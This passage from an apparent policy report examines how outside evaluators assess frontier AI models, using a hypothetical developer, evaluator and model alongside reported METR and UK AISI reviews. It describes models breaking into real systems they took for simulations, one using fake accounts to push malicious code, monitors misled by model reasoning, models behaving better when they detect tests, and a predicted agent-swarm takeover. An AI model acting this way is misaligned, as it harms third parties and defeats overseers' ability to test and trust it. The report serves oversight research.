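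The models in these tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for measuring what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. Reviewers who ask for a model without safeguards are therefore asking for the version that most needs containment, which the test environment has to provide.

Anthropic believes that cutting off internet access would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a connection to be realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. In such tests, the evaluator needs to restrict which systems the model can reach and watch the model closely.

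Before Tarn starts a test, someone who didn't build the environment should try to reach the outside world from inside it. The instructions should state which systems Heron may attack. None of Anthropic's four prompts did this. During the test, someone should watch the network traffic and be able to stop the run. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

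Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. These requirements are sensible, but like licensing, they could favor large evaluators. Developers could reduce the burden on small evaluators by offering a secure test environment that several evaluators can share, provided each can inspect it and keep its tests private.

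## Assessment while a model is being built

Even good access is less useful if it comes late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely get access to an unreleased model more than a few weeks before launch. Larkfield may already have made the most important decisions by the time Tarn first sees Heron.

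### From the training plan to release

Before Larkfield starts a large training run, Tarn has no model to test, but it can read the plan. Larkfield will have forecast Heron's abilities from smaller models, and Tarn can ask whether the company's security is good enough for a model that strong. It can also check whether Larkfield is keeping detailed virology protocols out of the training data, and whether the scoring used in training might reward cheating. Changes are easier to make at this stage. If someone raises the virology problem after training, Larkfield may have to train Heron again.

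Larkfield could also postpone the run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

During training, Tarn could run a short automatic test on each checkpoint. Suppose Heron completes one of the forty practice break-ins a quarter of the way through, two at the halfway point and seven at three-quarters. Larkfield could then tighten security before continuing, change the training or stop. Checkpoints can also show when an unwanted behavior began. If Heron starts cheating on coding tasks between the tenth checkpoint and the eleventh, Larkfield can examine the training between them and retrain from the tenth. A reviewer who saw only the finished model might catch the cheating but would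 struggle to work out when and why it began.

Before Larkfield uses Heron internally, Tarn would test what the model can do without safeguards and review the access Larkfield plans to give it. For example, Heron might be allowed to read all the company's code but not to approve changes. Larkfield could then use the findings to decide whether staff get Heron at all, with what permissions, and who monitors it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That short wait would give a reviewer a chance to object before the model starts helping to build its successor.

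Just before release, Tarn can test the finished model with the safeguards customers will encounter. Larkfield can still delay the launch, restrict it to certain customers or strengthen the filters, but it can't undo anything Heron has already done in-house. After release, Larkfield will keep updating Heron, and each update raises some of the same questions again on a smaller scale.

### Why internal use can't wait for a release review

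In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, "internal use" covers both unreleased models and internal versions of public models that have extra capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. Larkfield's staff could therefore be using a more dangerous version of Heron than its customers have, even after launch.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and security as the risks. A thief who can reach Larkfield's servers could steal a model before its launch. Models can also misbehave during internal use, as in the incidents that OpenAI described to METR in June.

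Faster research may be the hardest effect to reverse. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If Heron doubled Larkfield's pace during four months of internal use, the company would have made eight months of ordinary progress before a release review had finished.

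*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because what a company does with today's model shapes the models it can sell later. Outsiders notice when a public product goes wrong, and the company often fixes it, but they don't see internal failures. The paper also warns that rules may exempt "research" without defining where research ends, which could let Larkfield use Heron to work on its production code every day and call that research.

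If outside review is required only before release, a model that stays in-house never gets reviewed. Anthropic already had the unreleased Model 2 in July, and by the end of November it had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't get the in-house models reviewed.

### How long testers actually get

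Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers at least 20 business days, even for low-risk models. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses through basic prompting and red-teaming, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools suited to the model or re-run failed tests. These limits tend to make models look safer than they are. Suppose Tarn's break-in software crashes on the second day because Heron writes commands in an unfamiliar format, and Tarn needs until the fourth day to fix it. With one day left, Tarn may have to report a low score that partly reflects the problem with its own software.

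Lengthening the final test period would be difficult because new models arrive so quickly. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Twenty business days is more than a third of that gap. Some questions take longer than the whole gap to answer. Cotra says her colleagues spent "the last few months" investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A reviewer could do work like that only while the model is being developed.

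### What should trigger a review

Calendar dates are the simplest trigger for an assessment. Illinois will require annual audits, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require reports every six months. Larkfield can't dispute when a fixed date falls, but it could pass an audit in March and give its staff a much stronger model in April.

A trigger based on training compute can take effect before training starts, because Larkfield has to reserve the computers in advance. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. If a model needed 2 × 10^26 operations last year and methods have since become three times as efficient, Larkfield could now train an equally capable one with about 0.7 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would apply to last year's model but not to this year's.

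Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger, but someone must already be testing a model to know when it reaches the threshold, and the measurements are imprecise. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that task length was 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had required a review at 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached that threshold.

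Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research partly allows for this, since it applies when the company observes or *expects* a doubling of the pace. But expectations are easy to dispute, as Anthropic and Cotra's disagreement over this threshold showed. A capability trigger would work better if the outside reviewer could also declare it met.

Larkfield could also call Tarn in after any material change. This would cover changes that leave Heron's weights untouched, such as giving it internet access or control over the computers that train other models. But people can disagree about what counts as "material", as Google's argument over its updated Deep Think mode showed. Larkfield and Tarn could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on which changes count.

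Brundage and colleagues would combine several of these. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture, and do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover what changes daily. A compute trigger would also be useful for reviewing the training plan, since the other triggers mostly take effect once a model exists. Calendar dates work best as a fallback for when a developer reports no changes all year.

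### How far models move between audits

The length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the length grows roughly threefold in six months (1.7 doublings) and tenfold in twelve (3.3 doublings).

Suppose Heron can manage ten-hour tasks on the day of an annual audit. By the next audit, Larkfield's newest model could manage 100-hour tasks, equivalent to two and a half weeks of full-time work. If audits were half-yearly, the newest model would be managing tasks of about 32 hours by the next one. Reports also take time to write. If the auditor needed three months, the newest model could manage tasks almost twice as long as those in the findings by the time they appeared.

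The answer depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it vary with the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
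| 3.6 months | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |

The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put annual growth between about eight and thirteen times. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

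Naam (2026) raises a more serious challenge, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate what models do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's benchmark were 33 times those OpenAI measured inside the company, and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the case for frequent audits, because it would cancel out when one year's task length is divided by another's. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the tenfold figure is too high for everyday research work.

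Even at the slowest rate in the table, a year after an audit new models can complete tasks more than three times as long as the audited models could, so last year's tests reveal little about them. This doesn't make the new models three or ten times as dangerous, since longer tasks aren't necessarily more harmful. The pace could also increase. If AI's contribution to research cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, models would improve as much between half-yearly audits as they now do between annual ones.

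In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a more alarming reason for speed. He worried that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's prediction, but if it is even roughly right, such a swarm could emerge and do damage between two annual audits.

### Continuous assessment in practice

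Anthropic has gone furthest publicly in giving outsiders standing access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

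Amodei compares the outside evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Nolan (2026) calls the evaluators' access permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but it rests on a voluntary commitment.

Working on site helps reviewers mainly because they can talk to people there. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. If Tarn's reviewer notices a strange result at the eleventh checkpoint, she can ask the engineer about it that afternoon.

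Records made during development can partly substitute for an assessor's presence. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and independent verification. Larkfield could log each test on the day it happens, recording the checkpoint, the result and who approved the next step, in a file that nobody can later edit. If Tarn asked in October why staff had received Heron in March, it could then see what Larkfield knew in March instead of relying on later accounts that might be misremembered or self-serving.

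Automatic alerts can help assessors notice when a finding goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want assessors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and let it lapse when those no longer hold. Tarn might conclude that a particular version of Heron is safe for internal use as long as it has no internet access and a monitor reads every session. A program could check these conditions every hour. If an engineer connected Heron to the internet, Tarn would get an alert and the finding would lapse until Tarn had looked again. The program would miss any change that nobody had thought to include in its checks.

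Standing access also lets reviewers sample a model's ordinary work, which matters because models may behave differently when tested. Transluce found in August that frontier models adapted to whoever they seemed to be talking to, and were somewhat more cautious with AI lab employees. The average effect was small, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed it. Chiodo proposes sampling a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. He is right that sampling finds misbehavior only after it has begun, so it can't replace testing before internal use. But it may catch what the tests missed.

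### Delay, cost, unfinished models and capture

Developers can fairly object that reviews slow them down. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer test periods may delay releases and require more supervision by the company. At the current pace, a developer's rivals would improve by about 20% during a four-week wait. But much of this delay comes from starting the review late. If Tarn builds and debugs its tests on checkpoints while Larkfield is still training Heron, only the final run has to wait for the finished model. If that run reveals a serious problem, the release should be delayed.

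The supply of people limits embedded review more than money does. Placing six reviewers at each of twelve developers would take 72 people, about a quarter of a field of 300. That is feasible, but it would leave fewer people for other work, including the tests themselves. Badly chosen reviewers would also be expensive and learn very little, even with access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

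The objection that half-finished models reveal little is strongest for early checkpoints. Halfway through training, Heron may have learned a great deal about network security but fail every break-in because it can't yet follow instructions. Tarn could conclude almost nothing from that failure, but a success so early would be a serious warning. Briefly training Heron to follow instructions before the test would give a fairer result. Even then, Tarn should never assume that a reassuring result from a checkpoint holds for the finished model. Reviews of the training plan, the security and the records don't have these problems, because they don't depend on how finished Heron is.

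Reviewers who work inside a company may also come to see things its way. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating them every few months would help, but each newcomer would have to learn Larkfield's systems from scratch. Tarn could instead have its embedded staff collect the evidence and let colleagues who never work at Larkfield write the conclusions. The embedded staff should also leave any fixes to Larkfield, so they never have to judge their own advice.

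Outsiders need a way to tell whether a company's influence has weakened a report. In its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't examine the withheld evidence, much of which METR said was open to several interpretations, but they can see how heavily the conclusions rely on it.

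## How much an assessment can establish, and what actual reviews have found

Tarn could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger after an afternoon with Heron or after a year inside Larkfield. The year would justify far more confidence, but a reader who saw only the finding couldn't tell which review had produced it. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an assessment justifies. Unlike the access grades AL1 to AL3, an AAL also depends on how the auditors work and what they accept on the company's word.

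### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
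| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, incident records and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size |
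| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips and unannounced visits | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Suppose Larkfield says it ran the break-in tests before its staff started using Heron. At AAL-1, Tarn reads Larkfield's written statement and looks for glaring problems. At AAL-2, Tarn repeats a sample of the tests, reads some of the logs, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that it is examining the model Larkfield deploys. These checks would expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but not a second model that Larkfield never mentioned.

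An AAL-3 auditor would look for a second model by accounting for the company's computing power. If Larkfield's chips performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a year and its records cover only 3 × 10^26, the gap could hide a training run above the threshold in several US laws and bills. At AAL-4, the chips themselves would generate evidence of what they had run, so the auditor wouldn't rely on Larkfield's records. Several audit teams would work separately, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety standards, since each would have to assume the other might cheat.

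Taking a company's word is risky even when everyone there is honest. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so an AAL-1 auditor who had accepted its description of its safeguards would have missed the gap too.

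The lower levels also cover less of the company, so an auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the whole from accurate findings about one part, as Tarn could if it checked only Heron's public chat service. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. In a subtler case, Heron might refuse to write an intrusion tool in one chat, but a program that split the job among several chats could still get one. Or Tarn might find that Larkfield's customer-facing service is secure without ever examining the servers that hold the weights. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

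In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They described it as the peak of current practice and estimated, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They wanted the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon, and estimated that an audit at that level would cost $1 million or more. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardizing methods.

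They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they were uncertain about both dates. Either would cost several million dollars a year.

Some audits don't fit a single level. Tarn might spend months examining Heron's hacking ability but accept Larkfield's account of its physical security after one meeting. Giving each conclusion its own level would be more informative than giving one to the whole company.

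### What 300 clean trials rule out

Even with perfect access, testing has statistical limits. Suppose Tarn gives Heron 300 chances to sabotage a piece of code, and Heron never does. If Heron's true sabotage rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it would be lower still at any higher rate. Tarn can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%.

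Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

A model with a sabotage rate below the 1% limit could still sabotage many tasks. A model that sabotaged one task in 200 would have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. If Larkfield's staff gave that model 10,000 tasks a day, it would sabotage about 50 of them. Tarn would need about three million clean trials to rule out a rate above one in a million.

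The trials also have to be independent. If Tarn wrote ten scenarios and ran each 30 times, and Heron behaved the same way every time in a given scenario, Tarn would have only ten independent observations. Ten clean observations rule out only rates above about 26%.

A low failure rate offers less assurance when someone is trying to cause the failure. If Heron's safeguards fail once in 200 attempts, an attacker who automates 500 independent attempts has a better than 90% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker would do even better by learning from each refusal.

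A measured rate also depends on the situations testers choose. In one hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It found only the four cases it already knew about and nothing else as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

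Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and a hacking task, while most of the transcripts Anthropic searched showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic's count would also leave out any incident that its first automated scan missed, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that scan picked out.

### When the model outgrows the test

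Tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a network once, it has the ability. If it fails, the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time. If it also fails easier versions of the task, testers can make a reasonable case that it lacks the ability, but this gets harder as models improve.

METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June, giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of setting a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't set a limit without developing harder tasks.

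METR had to rely on less direct evidence. The results fitted the existing trend in capabilities, and Anthropic supplied a little more information that agreed with them. Mythos 5 also sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

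Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. In the August risk report, it kept its rating for automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is, it was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, running more of the same tests won't reveal how it behaves in use.

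Suppose Heron would sabotage 2% of its tasks in ordinary use, but recognizes 70% of Tarn's tests and always behaves well in those. Only 90 of the 300 trials could then reveal sabotage, and Heron would have about a 16% chance of passing all 90. If it recognized none of the tests, its chance of passing all 300 would be about 0.2%. If it recognized every test, it would always pass, and Tarn would learn nothing about its behavior in ordinary use, no matter how many trials Tarn ran.

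Evaluators and developers already treat it as a real possibility that models can tell when they are being tested. In its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR said this could make Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage overconfident. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

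Work by Transluce and by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra indicated that, by 2026, reading a model's reasoning was no longer a dependable way to catch it faking good behavior. Neither showed that models routinely do this, but the possibility had become harder to rule out.

An assessment may not establish why a model behaved as it did. During an AISI exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both investigated and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could have been because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

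The models could score well because they behave well in general or because they recognize that they are being tested, so running the exercise again wouldn't show which explanation is right. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the models' behavior in real work, or a comparison between an obvious test and a version without the clues that it is a test. If the good behavior disappeared when the clues were removed, test awareness would be the better explanation.

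A model that thinks it is being tested may take risks it would avoid if it thought the stakes were real. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models treated real systems as a simulation. A hacking exercise could therefore make a model look more reckless than it would be when working for a customer, though an obvious honesty test could still understate how often it would lie in that job.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

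In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It based its argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic gave four grounds for this last claim:

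- Its experience with earlier models made such a misalignment unlikely.
- Its experience with adversarially designed training made it somewhat unlikely.
- The way it had trained the models in question also made it somewhat unlikely.
- Its assessment of the finished models made it unlikely.

Together these grounds could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a hidden misalignment started at 20% and each of the four grounds independently halved the odds. The chance would fall to about 1.5%. If models had fooled Anthropic by recognizing tests, both in the past and this time, the first and last grounds would count as one, and the chance would be about 3%.

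Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which puts the review below AAL-1, because AAL-1 includes hands-on testing of the model. They worked under an agreement made before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and did not alter any conclusion.

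METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

A reviewer's reason for agreeing with a developer matters as much as the agreement, because some reasons stop holding as models improve. If Larkfield's safeguards work, they may keep working on the next model, but if Heron is safe only because it isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement weakens that reassurance. METR published its review on October 20, three months after the date the report covered, so the reassurance had probably weakened somewhat by then.

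Some examples in the internal report that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with the overall rating, but someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and would have had no way to discover the mistake.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have also often accepted the conclusion but criticized the argument. In May, apart from its complaints about the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on whether models could automate research completely and had overlooked the chance that they could speed it up dangerously well before then.

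Anthropic planned to revise the February report in response to the review. That is a good result, but if METR had published only its review of the corrected version, the public would have seen a better report and a milder review, with no sign of what had been wrong. METR instead published both the original and updated reviews and recommended that people read the original. METR (2026) likewise published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

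More access doesn't always bring more certainty. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, it had the private risk report and extensive other non-public data. Yet METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about how to combine this evidence. Since both groups were looking at the same material, their uncertainty came from the difficulty of the question, and more documents might not have reduced it much.

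METR also examined OpenAI, and in October 2026 it reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### A government hacking test

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models are narrower than METR's reviews but support firmer conclusions. AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones.

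The harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no built-in weak path, so a model could succeed only by finding a route its designers hadn't put there. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit such a route on their own.

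GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median model usage cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

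Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. The attacks show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but because all 12 were on that one network, they don't show how many real companies' networks it could break into.

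Three features of the test made success easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect public use. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The lack of defenders may matter most for judging the danger to a well-run company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An intruder who spends 15 hours experimenting inside a real network has many chances to set off an alarm, and a good security team could cut off the intruder's access after the first one. But many organizations have nobody watching overnight, and for them a range without defenders is fairly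 realistic.

Another evaluator's results for GPT-6 Astra were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never finished Zero Energy, completed 17% of the Hard challenges.

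These results are consistent with AISI's, because breaking into a company network and finding a new flaw in a well-tested product are different tasks, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Difficulty labels reflect what designers expected and may not match how hard a challenge is for a model, as the higher score on Hard than on Medium challenges suggests. If Larkfield could choose which evaluator to quote, it could describe the same model as unbeaten or as unable to solve a single top-level challenge.

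AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model about a week later and rated its cyber capability as reaching the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own framework. AISI published its results on December 1 and said they supported that rating, so the public got independent confirmation only after the release. AISI ran the test with the safeguards switched off, so the test can't show whether the released model's safeguards are strong enough to contain that capability.

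### Could a clean report do harm?

People may conclude more from a report that finds no danger than its evidence supports. Suppose Tarn writes that three weeks of black-box testing turned up no evidence that Heron reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Larkfield's sales team then tells customers that independent experts have checked Heron, a newspaper writes that auditors have cleared it, and a legislator decides that a stricter law is unnecessary. Although Tarn's sentence was accurate, everyone may now be less careful than if Tarn had never written it.

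How much a clean report should reassure people depends on how often the reviewer clears dangerous models. Say that one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and that the reviewer clears 95% of the models that don't. If the reviewer misses the problem 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 1%. If the reviewer misses it 60% of the time, a clean report with identical wording could lower the chance only to about 6.6%.

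Nobody knows how often assessments miss the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that people are "putting the cart before the horse" when they talk about verifying and auditing safety. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could show to be false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark might mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Cotra supports a role for third parties, but thinks evidence about risk should be public so that standards don't rest on opaque judgment.

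Gyges (2026) makes a blunter version of the objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. In Gyges's view, embedding METR at Anthropic looks so much like supervision that it could weaken the case for real supervision.

Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, but its reviews can still tell the public something useful. Without METR's October review, people outside Anthropic would have had the company's "low" rating but no independent opinion that the argument for it was inadequate. The review probably made its readers less confident in Anthropic's safeguards rather than falsely reassuring them.

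The usual reply to the objection is that reports can state their own limits, and several have done so prominently. METR wrote in its short summary on Mythos 5 that it had failed to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Such warnings would be easier to compare if reports used assurance levels, as auditors in other fields do when they distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance.

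It is less certain that the warnings will reach the public. They did in the coverage of Zero Energy, where Constantin mentioned directly under the headline that the safeguards were off, and Thesis9 listed all three main limits in its first paragraph. But that result was alarming and the limits made it less so, which gave OpenAI no reason to want them left out. The limits of a clean report make it less reassuring, so the company that paid for it has a strong incentive to omit them from its advertising. Larkfield's contract could require it to include Tarn's main caveat whenever it cites the finding.

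The word "audit" can also mislead people. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. They include it anyway because it provides better evidence than self-assessment alone and gives the field a starting point. Calling it an audit is reasonable among specialists, who will look up the level. Most other people will associate "audit" with a company's financial accounts, so "limited test" would be a safer public name for three weeks of black-box access.

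Tarn could make its report most useful by adding an estimate of how often it misses flaws. Larkfield could secretly build known flaws into ten copies of Heron, such as a hidden trigger or a habit of failing certain tests on purpose, and mix them with ten ordinary copies. If Tarn found six of the ten flaws, its estimated miss rate for flaws of that kind would be about 40%. The estimate would be rough, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training. But it would give readers a reason to trust a clean report more when the reviewer's miss rate is low.

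## State laws: Illinois, California, New York and Virginia

So far, Larkfield has been free to decide whether Tarn sees Heron, but US states have begun to limit that freedom. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, while California and New York only require them to describe how they use outside reviewers.

### Disclosure before audits

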